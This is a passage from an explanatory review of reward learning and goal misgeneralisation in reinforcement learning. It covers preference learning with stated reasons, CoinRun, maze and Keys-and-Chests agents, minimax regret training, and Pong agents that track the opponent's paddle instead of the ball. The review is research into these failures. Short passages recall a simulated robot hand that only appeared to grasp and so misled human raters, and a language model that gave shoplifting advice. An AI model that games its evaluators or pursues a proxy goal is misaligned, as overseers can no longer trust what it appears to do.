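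Without the consistency loss, the four-task average from state inputs falls from 0.878 to 0.745, well below the 0.864 of the pooled model that never received a reason. Requiring the reason to predict the choice helps little if colour can still influence the rest of the reward.

Collecting reasons takes effort, so the researchers also tried giving them for only some pairs. With Pick and Place pooled and state inputs, ReCouPLe-EC scored 0.820 on swapped Pick pairs with all the reasons and 0.783 with a quarter of them, or 250 per task. The standard pooled model scored 0.600. Replacing the single reason with 16 paraphrases raised the score to 0.867, although some paraphrases, such as "red cube is larger", mentioned colour.

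Adding comparisons helped ReCouPLe more than it helped the standard model. As the number of pairs per task rose from 200 to 2,000, ReCouPLe-EC's accuracy on swapped Pick pairs rose from 0.733 to 0.913, while the standard pooled model's rose from 0.573 to 0.693. In Place, the standard model's accuracy peaked at 1,000 pairs and fell to 0.767 at 2,000.

### A misleading background

In the cube tasks, the two runs differ little except in which cube the arm handles. Hwang and colleagues also planted a cue in runs that differ in many ways, using Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In Push, the arm pushes a puck to a goal, and in Push-Wall it also has to get the puck past a wall. The preferred runs came from a scripted expert with a little random noise in its actions, and the others came from the same expert with ten times as much noise. In Push, the preferred runs had a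 blue background and the others a grey one, and in Push-Wall the colours were reversed. For the test, the researchers swapped the backgrounds in each task.

| Task, swapped background | Standard, one task | Standard, both tasks | ReCouPLe-EC | ReCouPLe-IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.233 | 0.367 | 0.713 | 0.793 |
| Push-Wall | 0.113 | 0.227 | 0.760 | 0.900 |

The standard model usually scored the clumsy run higher when that run had the right background. Good and bad behaviour were easy to tell apart, so a subtle intended feature can't explain the failure. Pooling the two tasks helped only a little.

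ReCouPLe-IC did better than ReCouPLe-EC in this test, although ReCouPLe-EC did better in most of the cube results from state inputs. The reasons given for preferring a run varied from pair to pair, and included pushing the puck closer to the goal and keeping a firm grip on it. When the reason is a firmer grip, the preferred run may also be better in other ways that deserve reward. ReCouPLe-EC penalises the model for using those differences, while ReCouPLe-IC lets it use them as long as the stated reason counts for more.

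### From rewards to policies

To test whether better rewards produce better behaviour, Hwang and colleagues used the reward models to score recorded runs of mixed quality from the cube tasks with swapped colours, then trained policies on the scored recordings without further practice. ReCouPLe's rewards led to higher success rates than those from the standard pooled model or RFP, most noticeably in Pick and Pull. They also led to better policies than imitating the recordings did, so the rewards added useful information about which runs to follow.

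The gain in Pull is surprising because ReCouPLe's reward models were slightly less accurate there than the alternatives. This may be because accuracy depends only on how the model ranks two runs, while a policy learns from the size of the reward at each step.

These policies learned in environments where the colours were already swapped, so the experiment tests the reward models, not whether a policy trained with a sound reward and the usual colours would still come to rely on colour. To test that, the researchers would have to train a policy while the larger cube was always red and then swap the colours. Recording which cube the arm handles would also help distinguish choosing the wrong cube from fumbling the grip.

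In another Meta-World experiment, which had no planted cue, the researchers trained reward models on three tasks and tested them on a fourth, picking up a puck and placing it on a goal. Accuracy on the new task was 0.547 for the standard model, 0.553 for RFP, 0.663 for ReCouPLe-EC and 0.627 for ReCouPLe-IC. Across the Meta-World tasks, accuracy in unfamiliar conditions had a correlation of 0.924 with the success of the resulting policies, but this comes from only four methods and needs to be confirmed with more. Tien and colleagues found that accuracy on familiar pairs was a poor guide to policy success, so the choice of test pairs may matter more than whether accuracy is the measure.

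### Asking about features directly

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, take a more direct approach for cases where the features can be listed. Their annotators choose between two mushrooms, then say which one they prefer for colour, for shape, and so on. They also describe in their own words which features mattered to their choice. The method assumes that any feature they don't mention was irrelevant.

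The program uses that assumption to generate new training data. If a feature didn't matter, swapping its values between the two mushrooms shouldn't change the choice, so the program swaps them and keeps the label. When one of the six features is mentioned, the other five can be swapped in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, and each gives a new labelled pair.

In the toy box example, this produces the missing comparison. A user chooses the large red box over the small blue one and says that size mattered. The program then swaps the colours and records that the user prefers a large blue box to a small red one, without having to show the user that pair.

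The same swap would have been possible in the state version of the cube tasks, where each cube's colour and size are separate numbers. Hwang and colleagues present RFP as an extension of this method, arguing that their setting has no hand-designed features. That is true of the images but less so of the state inputs. RFP omits the swapping, so its results are little evidence of how well swapping would have worked. With images, a program would have to recolour the cubes in every frame, and a feature such as clumsiness would be even harder to swap.

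Peng and colleagues tested how quickly reward models learn, not whether they avoid relying on a planted cue. The pairs in their mushroom task were random, so no irrelevant feature consistently accompanied the good mushrooms. With simulated annotators, the full method needed fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, and the advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. The full method also did better in a flight-booking task, where a language model converted real written descriptions into lists of relevant features.

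They then recruited 36 people in three groups of 12. The first group only chose between mushrooms, the second also compared each feature, and the third also described what mattered. The third group's answers trained the best reward models. This group didn't take significantly longer than the first, but the second group did. With groups this small, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in effort.

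### Whether the stated reason is the real one

None of these experiments tested whether people know their own reasons. In the mushroom study, Peng and colleagues gave the participants the reward functions and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score. A participant who wrote that colour mattered was reporting the instructions, which they could check.

Hwang and colleagues generated their reasons with a program. In the cube tasks the reason was always correct. In the main Meta-World experiments, the program calculated how much each component of the true reward favoured the preferred run, and chose component j as the reason with probability

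P(reason j) = exp(Δⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Δₖ)

where Δⱼ is the advantage from that component. If a firm grip contributes 2 to the preference and progress towards the goal contributes 0, the program names the grip 88% of the time. This imitates a person who sometimes mentions a secondary reason. But every reason still comes from the true reward, so the simulated annotator never gives one that has nothing to do with the task. The researchers acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy.

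A wrong reason can do more harm than a missing one. If a user who wants large boxes carelessly says "because it's red", the swapping method will generate pairs in which a small red box beats a large blue one, and the reward model will learn the error from many new examples. ReCouPLe will likewise train the reward model to attribute the choice to redness.

Annotators can also give sincere reasons that are mistaken. OpenAI's simulated hand hovered in front of an object and only appeared to grasp it, but the people who watched the clip would probably have said they preferred it because the hand was grasping the object. ReCouPLe would then learn to associate the word "grasping" with the appearance of a grasp, because annotators can't put information they lack into their reasons.

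In other cases, a stated reason may explain a choice poorly but still be a good guide to what the person wants. Suppose an annotator is drawn to bright colours without noticing, and picks the red box in close cases while believing they chose it for its size. Their explanation, "because it's larger", is partly false. But they meant to choose by size, so a reward model that followed the stated reason would serve them better than one that fitted their choices exactly.

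The obvious way to check a stated reason is to show the person a few pairs in which it conflicts with the suspected correlate. If someone who cites size repeatedly picks the small red box over the large blue one, colour is influencing the choices. But a designer who can produce such pairs could add them to the training data, which would make the stated reasons unnecessary. Stated reasons are most useful, but also hardest to check, when the designer doesn't know which correlate to vary or can't produce the conflicting pairs.

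## The coin or the end of the level

A policy can learn the wrong feature even when the reward is exactly right, so repairing a reward model with better comparisons and stated reasons does not rule out the problem. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this with simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agents got their points from a short program instead of a reward model trained on human preferences. The program rewarded the right thing, but the agents still learned to head for something else. This matters for preference-trained policies because a perfect reward model would have given the same points in the same training levels, so it would not have prevented the result.

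Shah and colleagues describe a possible case that does involve preferences. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. It may have learned to be informative from questions where informative answers do no harm. But the labellers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the labels would be at fault. The games don't have this uncertainty because their reward is known to be correct.

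### Scoring skill and goal separately

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on screen images from 100,000 computer-generated levels. In these levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they moved it to random places that the agent could reach.

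A low score in the test could mean that the agent has lost its skills, or that it plays as well as before but goes to the wrong place. The conference slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* include an example of the first, in which a change in image contrast makes the agent fail. To distinguish the two, the researchers measured skill by how often the agent died or got stuck in ordinary levels. They tested its goal by moving the coin and counting how often the agent reached the end of the level without collecting it. An agent that dies on the way does not add to the second count.

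The agents kept their skills and generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed it less often than expected from the invisible-coin baseline, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over 10 seeds. Their agents also went to the end of the level, and earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The main result therefore doesn't depend on one algorithm or one run, though the coin's slight influence may depend on either.

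### A few random coins

CoinRun's levels varied widely in layout, enemies and obstacles, which taught the agents to handle new levels. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so this variety didn't separate the two. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test, and raising that percentage reduced the misses further.

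The effect is surprisingly large, given how little reward the agents could gain by aiming for the coin. In a later experiment, a standard agent collected a randomly placed coin in about 59% of levels without aiming for it. At that rate, an agent that ignored the coin would fail in 41% of the levels with random coins. Only 2% of levels had random coins, so it would lose less than 1% of its total reward.

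Shah and colleagues varied the training levels differently, placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of every level. After training, their agents collected coins anywhere in the level, even near the start, where they had never seen one. They had often seen coins that were not quite at the end.

Both remedies require the designer to already suspect that the agent is following position. Shah and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty, since nobody can list in advance everything that stays fixed in training. They also note that many demonstrations, including most of their own, were built to produce the failure, so these provide little evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

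One of their cases did arise unplanned. Other researchers had trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside a partner that knew the order. When the partner visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it. The agent's observations included the points it lost at each wrong sphere, so it had the information it needed to stop.

### Moving right or reaching the wall

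An agent that goes to "the end of the level" might have learned to move right, or to go to the tall wall that stands next to the coin in every training level. Both rules produce the same behaviour as long as the wall is solid, so Langosco and colleagues made it permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 test episodes and carried on through it every time (95% interval 97% to 100%), which showed that it had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall.

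The training algorithm also produced a second network, which had learned something else. In *actor-critic* methods, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onwards. Write V(s) for that estimate, r for the reward from one step, and γ for the discount factor. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the algorithm calculates

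δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If δ is positive, the step turned out better than the critic predicted, and the algorithm makes the action more likely. The version used in CoinRun combines the δ values from several steps.

To see what the critic responded to, the researchers compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Attribution maps had been less conclusive because they highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, so the coin might still have mattered a little.

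With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell after the agent passed through. If the actor had followed the critic, it would have stopped at the wall or turned back. The two probably differed because each step to the right in training brought the wall closer and raised V, so the actor only had to learn to keep moving right. It could not go too far in any training level, so it never received a negative δ that would have trained it to stop. The critic isn't used to choose actions after training, so it couldn't correct the actor then.

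Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could rely on the wrong feature even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation. A tester who finds that the reward model and the critic both respond to the coin would therefore still have to test the policy.

### Cheese, keys and shields

The same researchers trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The larger the region, the more often the mouse found cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. A little variation near the usual place therefore helped less here than in Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun.

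The agent in Keys and Chests makes a different kind of mistake, because the wrong goal it learns is a step towards the right one. It picks up keys in a maze and earns a reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying.

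Keys are an attractive substitute because an agent finds them sooner and more often than it opens chests, so they give earlier signs of progress. Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where apples add points, monsters subtract points, and a shield protects against one monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, and learned to collect shields. When the episodes were lengthened to 200 steps and nothing else changed, the monsters were often all destroyed, and these agents kept collecting useless shields instead of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters, and they switched to apples.

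### Colour or shape

In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, 95% interval about 82% to 94%), not counting mazes where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The training did not determine whether colour or shape was the intended feature, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines.

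The interval allows for chance differences between mazes but not for problems with the test. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek examined the shrunken images and found that the line objects had vanished about half the time and the gems only about 20% of the time. An agent can't choose a red line that it can't see. When the researchers redrew both objects to keep them visible, the first agent they trained still preferred the gem, so visibility can't be the whole explanation.

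Their later results, with different seeds and coloured lines, suggested that the agents were following one of the image's colour channels. A further test on plain black backgrounds supports this. An agent that detects objects through the green channel can see a yellow gem but not a red line. How strongly an agent preferred a green line to a red one accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

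Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference, with shape usually influencing agents' choices more than colour. They trained 298 agents in small mazes to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some of them on one object and then another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The mazes, colours and shapes all differed from those in the earlier experiments, so it would be unsafe to claim that such agents generally prefer either colour or shape.

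Brown and Young tried instead to predict the preferences from an agent's training history. Their model gives each feature a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object raises those values until their sum reaches a fixed level, and the values of more noticeable features rise faster. The arithmetic is the same as in the box example, where recording red as 3 instead of 1 made colour contribute nine times as much to the score as size.

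In an invented example, the fixed level is 5, and the value of shape rises four times as fast as that of colour. An agent trained on a red cross ends with a value of 4 for crosses and 1 for red. It then trains on a black cross, which already scores 4 for its shape. The remaining 1 is split into 0.8 for crosses and 0.2 for black. Red keeps its value of 1 because no red object appeared in this stage. The red cross is now worth 5.8 and the black cross 5. Using the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that the agent will pick the red cross in about 69% of the cases where it reaches either, even though it trained most recently on the black one.

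Brown and Young observed both effects in this example. Features from the first stage kept their value after the second, and a shared feature prevented new ones from gaining much. Their full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. With a single set of 57 fitted numbers, it predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives they tried, including one based only on the last stage of training. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the example suggests. They trained each agent with only one seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that seeds can matter a great deal in this setting.

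These effects may be relevant to preference training because it often follows other training. A policy that already relies on a colour may continue to do so after preference training, even if people's preferences did not favour this.

### What a scripted agent leaves open

The agent that collected about 59% of the moved coins comes from *CoinRun*, a 2023 paper by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues. The agent collected 59.13% over 50,000 levels, compared with 55.50% for the rightward-moving script, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

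The gap still doesn't show that the agent was looking for coins. The script ignores monsters and pits, so it often dies before it reaches the coin. A trained agent that ignored coins but survived longer would run into more of them. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation, and they show a level in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it. An invisible coin makes a better baseline than a script because the same trained agent, with the same skills, can play with the coin visible and invisible.

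Their remedy gives the agent more than one idea of what the reward might be. It has four steps:

1. The agent explores 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right, and saves images from the first 50 time steps. It receives no reward there.
2. An algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from the original training. It produces two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
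3. A person looks at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chooses the coin.
4. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

This agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. Another version, which skipped the human choice and trained on the average of the two candidates, collected it in 65.42%. In the third step, the person chooses between two images in which the coin and the end of the level conflict. One answer was enough because the algorithm had already narrowed the question to the right two candidates.

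Armstrong and colleagues call the result a more than four-fold improvement because the new agent beat the script by 16.20 points and the standard agent beat it by 3.63. If the standard agent's lead came only from staying alive longer, that ratio means very little. The difference between the two agents, 12.57 points, is more informative, but it includes the benefit of practising in levels with moved coins, which the standard agent never did. A fairer control would give the standard agent the same 100,000 steps, rewarded for reaching the end. ACE is also proprietary, and some of the researchers who ran the test were from the company that owns it, so outsiders would find it hard to check the result. The best evidence that ACE changed the agent's behaviour in the intended way is a level in which the new agent turns back for the coin while the standard agent stays at the wall.

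### Whether an agent that moves right has a goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* means competently pursuing the wrong goal, so the term depends on what counts as pursuing one. To make this precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. On one, τ comes from an agent trying to achieve some reward R. On the other, it comes from a device d, a fixed rule that reacts to what is in front of it. Each explanation averages over many possibilities:

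p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over devices

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agent(τ) is larger than p_device(τ).

The researchers calculated both probabilities in a 20 × 20 grid, where a device could see only what kind of cell lay directly ahead. Smaller numbers in the middle columns mean the explanation makes the path more probable.

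| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula separates misplaced goals from lost skills, as intended. However, the researchers used a program to generate these paths as clear examples of each type, so the calculation doesn't classify any trained network. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and they didn't apply it to CoinRun.

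CoinRun is also where the word "goal" seems most doubtful. A rule such as "move right, and jump when something is in the way" is a device in this sense, and the rightward-moving script was an even simpler one. The permeable wall is evidence against the agent having a destination. An observer could reasonably say that the agent has a habit of moving right and that calling this a goal adds nothing.

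Shah and colleagues avoid part of the problem by using a weaker definition, on which behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing some task well, even if the agent doesn't represent that task internally. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new environment. They count it as capable if it could learn the task with little extra training compared with learning from scratch. The ACE agent's final training lasted only 0.05% as long as the original 200 million steps, which suggests that CoinRun meets this condition.

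If an agent's goal is defined by how an observer can describe its behaviour, many goals can fit the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either by watching behaviour or by looking for goals inside a network. If they are right, "the agent pursues the corner" is partly the observer's choice of description.

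In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking networks, which had trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 new mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after allowing for the length of the route. So the policy seems to rely on both features, with their influence depending on the maze. Three measures of distance between the cheese, the corner and the point of choice predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, so using the distances removes less than 40% of the errors, and much of the choice is still unexplained. Dorn, Alex and Krueger, in *Goal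 Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, likewise found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no apparent reason.

Mini and colleagues also found 11 of 128 channels in a middle layer of the network that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely action in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

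These edits show that the network contains a signal for where the cheese is and that the signal affects where the mouse goes, but they don't settle whether the network has a goal. For a test of reliance, how we describe the policy matters less than whether the description predicts what the policy will do next. At the permeable wall, the policy did what "moves right" predicted rather than what "goes to the wall" predicted.

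### Searching for the levels that separate the goals

If a few conflict levels can correct a policy, training could try to find them automatically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this by training for *minimax regret*. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is how far it falls short of the best possible policy there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the policy's regret is high, and the policy trains on those. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere. The adversary will therefore choose more mazes with the cheese elsewhere, until going to the corner no longer pays.

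In theory, a policy whose average regret is at most ε on the worst mix of levels the adversary could choose also has an average regret of at most ε on every other mix, including the one it meets after training. This would rule out any policy that lost more than ε on average by going to the corner.

The experiments used three mazes: one with the cheese usually in a corner, one with the cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. With ordinary training, the mouse followed the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of the training levels separated the two goals. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough in other environments. In the corner maze, 1% was enough for every version of minimax regret training tested. The best version succeeded in all three mazes at every share above zero tested, down to one level in 100,000.

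That version used a separate program to calculate the best possible reward in each maze, and real tasks rarely come with one. Without such a program, the adversary has to estimate the best reward from what the policy has already achieved. In Keys and Chests, the policy seldom did well in the levels that mattered, so these estimates gave no evidence that a better result was possible, and one method did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also needs some conflict levels to start from, or a way of editing levels that can create them.

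Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in those rare levels, which is a demanding assumption for a reward model. If the reward favoured colour over size, as in some versions of the box example, the adversary would select rooms that train the robot to fetch the wrong box.

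## The ball or the opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is an Atari table-tennis game in which the agent and an opponent controlled by the game each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. A player scores by getting the ball past the other. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents with high scores were positioning their paddle based on the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The correlation between the opponent's paddle and the ball comes from the way the game moves the opponent, and was not introduced for an experiment.

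The agents learned from the game's score, not from preferences. The score is a correct reward for winning at Pong, so the fault arose in the policy, which makes this another case of goal misgeneralisation.

### Why the opponent's paddle reveals the ball's position

The game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height follows the ball's with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded both heights every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996.

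A rough calculation shows how useful such a copy is. Heights in the game range over 156 pixels. If the ball's heights are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is 45 pixels, and predicting the ball's height from the opponent's paddle leaves a typical error of

45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it still hits the ball when its centre is up to about 8 pixels off. An agent that followed the opponent's paddle and ignored the ball would return most shots. The correlation between the ball and the opponent's paddle may be somewhat different in a good player's long rallies, since a random player loses most points quickly.

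An agent that follows the opponent's paddle wins nearly as many points as one that follows the ball, so the score barely distinguishes them. Recording the agent's movements in ordinary games doesn't help much either, because the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996. If a tester models the height of the agent's paddle as a weighted sum of those two heights, the variance of each estimated weight is 1 / (1 − 0.996²) ≈ 125 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The tester would need about 125 times as much data for the same precision.

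Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents may prefer the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen and is therefore a less reliable guide. This explanation is plausible for agents that see the screen, but less convincing for their own agents, which received the objects' positions from the game's memory.

A good player watches the opponent to aim for the part of the court left open, but using the opponent to locate the ball is a mistake. Attribution maps of ordinary agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a map of a good player would.

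### A policy that people can read

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem with agents they call SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents). A *concept bottleneck* is a stage in a model where all the information has to take the form of quantities that people understand, such as an object's position. A SCoBot has two of these stages, followed by a rule for choosing actions:

1. An object extractor turns the screen into a list of objects with their properties, including type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
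2. A set of fixed functions computes relations from the list, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's velocity.
3. An action selector chooses a move from these relations and, where needed, from the objects' basic properties.

If ω is the extractor, μ the relation functions and ρ the action selector, the policy for a state s is

π(s) = ρ(μ(ω(s)))

Only ρ learns from the game's score. It starts as a small neural network, because networks are easier to train by reinforcement learning. An existing algorithm called VIPER then converts the network into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

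In an invented example, the agent's paddle is at vertical position 100, the ball at 120 and the opponent's paddle at 118, with larger numbers lower on the screen. The relation functions give the ball's position as 20 pixels below the agent's paddle and the opponent's as 18 pixels below it. One tree might test whether the ball is more than 10 pixels below the agent's paddle, and another might test whether the opponent's paddle is. Both trees move the agent's paddle down, but a person reading them can immediately see which object each one uses.

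Delfosse and colleagues followed the decisions of a SCoBot trained on ordinary Pong and found that it based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They then hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of a random player, as did those of ordinary deep agents, which use a neural network to choose actions directly from screen images.

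Readability depends on a good list of objects. In the main experiments, the list came from the game's memory and was almost free of errors, whereas a robot would need to detect objects in camera images. The researchers also simulated a worse detector, which missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. The neural-network version of the agents still learned comparable policies in every game tested except Kangaroo. A list of objects also leaves out some things that matter, such as the maze layout in Ms. Pac-Man.

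### Deleting the opponent

A person who finds an unwanted relation in the tree can remove it and train the agent again. However, removing only the distance between the paddles might not be enough, because a neural network can recompute it by subtraction if the positions of both paddles remain in the input. In a separate experiment, Delfosse and colleagues removed all the relations and left only the objects' properties. This noticeably hurt the neural-network agents in just one of nine games, although it hurt the decision trees in six.

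For Pong, they therefore deleted the opponent from the list of objects, which removes its position and every relation involving it. The table gives scores in ordinary Pong, averaged over three training seeds. A score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21.

| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong |
|---|---|
| SCoBot with all objects | 17.2 ± 1.9 |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 ± 1.8 |
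| Deep agent | 16.4 ± 1.5 |
| Random player | −20.7 |

The deletion did not measurably hurt the agent's performance in ordinary play, even though the agent could no longer see where to aim. Delfosse and colleagues explain that it can win with steep shots, which the opponent struggles to reach. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the deletion, because they also removed colours, some relations and two redundant actions from the second agent.

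When the opponent was hidden, the agent whose input never included it kept playing well, while the performance of the agent that received all the objects collapsed. Hiding the opponent couldn't have affected the first agent, but its success shows that an agent can win without seeing the opponent, so the other agents' collapse wasn't inevitable.

Delfosse and colleagues also describe a fix that leaves the opponent in the input. They gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, mainly to speed up early learning. An agent playing at random needs about 2,230 steps to win a point, and with the extra reward a new agent won one about every 820 steps. They also report that the resulting agents did not rely on the opponent. One possible reason is that an error of several pixels doesn't affect the score as long as the paddle hits the ball, whereas every pixel of error reduces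 the extra reward. The 4-pixel error from following the opponent would then reduce the agent's reward at every step.

### An opponent that stops moving

Hiding a paddle produces an image that never occurs in the ordinary game, so an agent might fail because the screen looks strange. A less drastic state intervention keeps the paddle visible but stops it from following the ball. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) includes this intervention in a toolkit of modified Atari games.

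The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the game's memory during play. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Overwriting cell 21 moves the paddle, but overwriting cell 50 has no lasting effect because the game replaces the value at the next step. In the "lazy enemy" version, HackAtari compares the ball's last two positions to determine its direction. While the ball is moving towards the agent, HackAtari holds the opponent's paddle at the height where it hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again.

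This is a conflict test, because the ball and the opponent's paddle now indicate different places for the agent's paddle. The researchers trained agents with three seeds for 10 million frames using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 ± 3.4 | −12.6 ± 2.4 |
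| PPO agent trained with the lazy opponent | not given | 18.1 ± 4.4 |
| People | −13.7 ± 2.3 | −12.2 ± 6.4 |
| Random player | not given | −20.1 ± 0.4 |

A score of 16.0 corresponds to winning about 21–5, and −12.6 to losing about 8–21, so the agent's share of the points fell from about 81% to 29%. The agent trained with the lazy opponent scored 18.1, which shows that this version is easy enough to win.

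The ordinary agent still did better than a random player. It may have made some use of the ball, or it may only have waited level with the motionless opponent, which would be enough to return the flattest shots. A script that matches the opponent's vertical position would therefore be a better baseline than a random player.

The human comparison is weak for Pong. At least three people practised until they felt comfortable, then played each version for five minutes. The change didn't make them play worse, but they lost heavily in both versions. After its performance collapsed, the agent played about as well as these beginners.

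*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with at least eight people for each of 15 games. Average human scores rose in 13 of the simplified games, including Pong. Everyone played the simplified version last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

They also tested six training algorithms on the lazy opponent, using agents trained for up to 200 million frames. Scores for five of them fell from between 5 and 20 to between −13 and −18. PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, so it had not learned to follow the ball even with twenty times as much training as in *HackAtari*. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6.

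The paper describes its three seeds as training seeds in one place and evaluation seeds in another. If they were evaluation seeds, each algorithm's result may come from a single trained network.

### Why simplified games make useful tests

By 2025, HackAtari had grown to more than 224 variations of 33 games, most of them meant to be easier than the originals. For example, one version of Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, stops all the cars. Blüml and colleagues argue that failure in a harder game is ambiguous, because the agent may have learned the right approach but lack the skill for the new difficulty, whereas added difficulty can't explain failure in an easier game.

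However, a game that is easier for people may not be easier for a learning algorithm. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her captured joey while monkeys attack her. With the monkeys and falling coconuts removed, people in the *HackAtari* study scored 12,200 on average, while PPO agents trained on the ordinary game scored 0. But agents trained on this version also scored 0, because without monkeys to punch they rarely found reward to learn from. The competence check therefore fails, and we can infer little from the ordinary agents' 0 about which features they relied on.

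Kangaroo also has a problem with its reward. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys gave 4.5 times as much reward as the rescue described in the game's manual, so an agent that ignores the joey is doing what the game rewards. In Pong, by contrast, winning points was the right goal, and retraining showed that the agents could have achieved it against the lazy opponent.

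### The wrong object or general fragility

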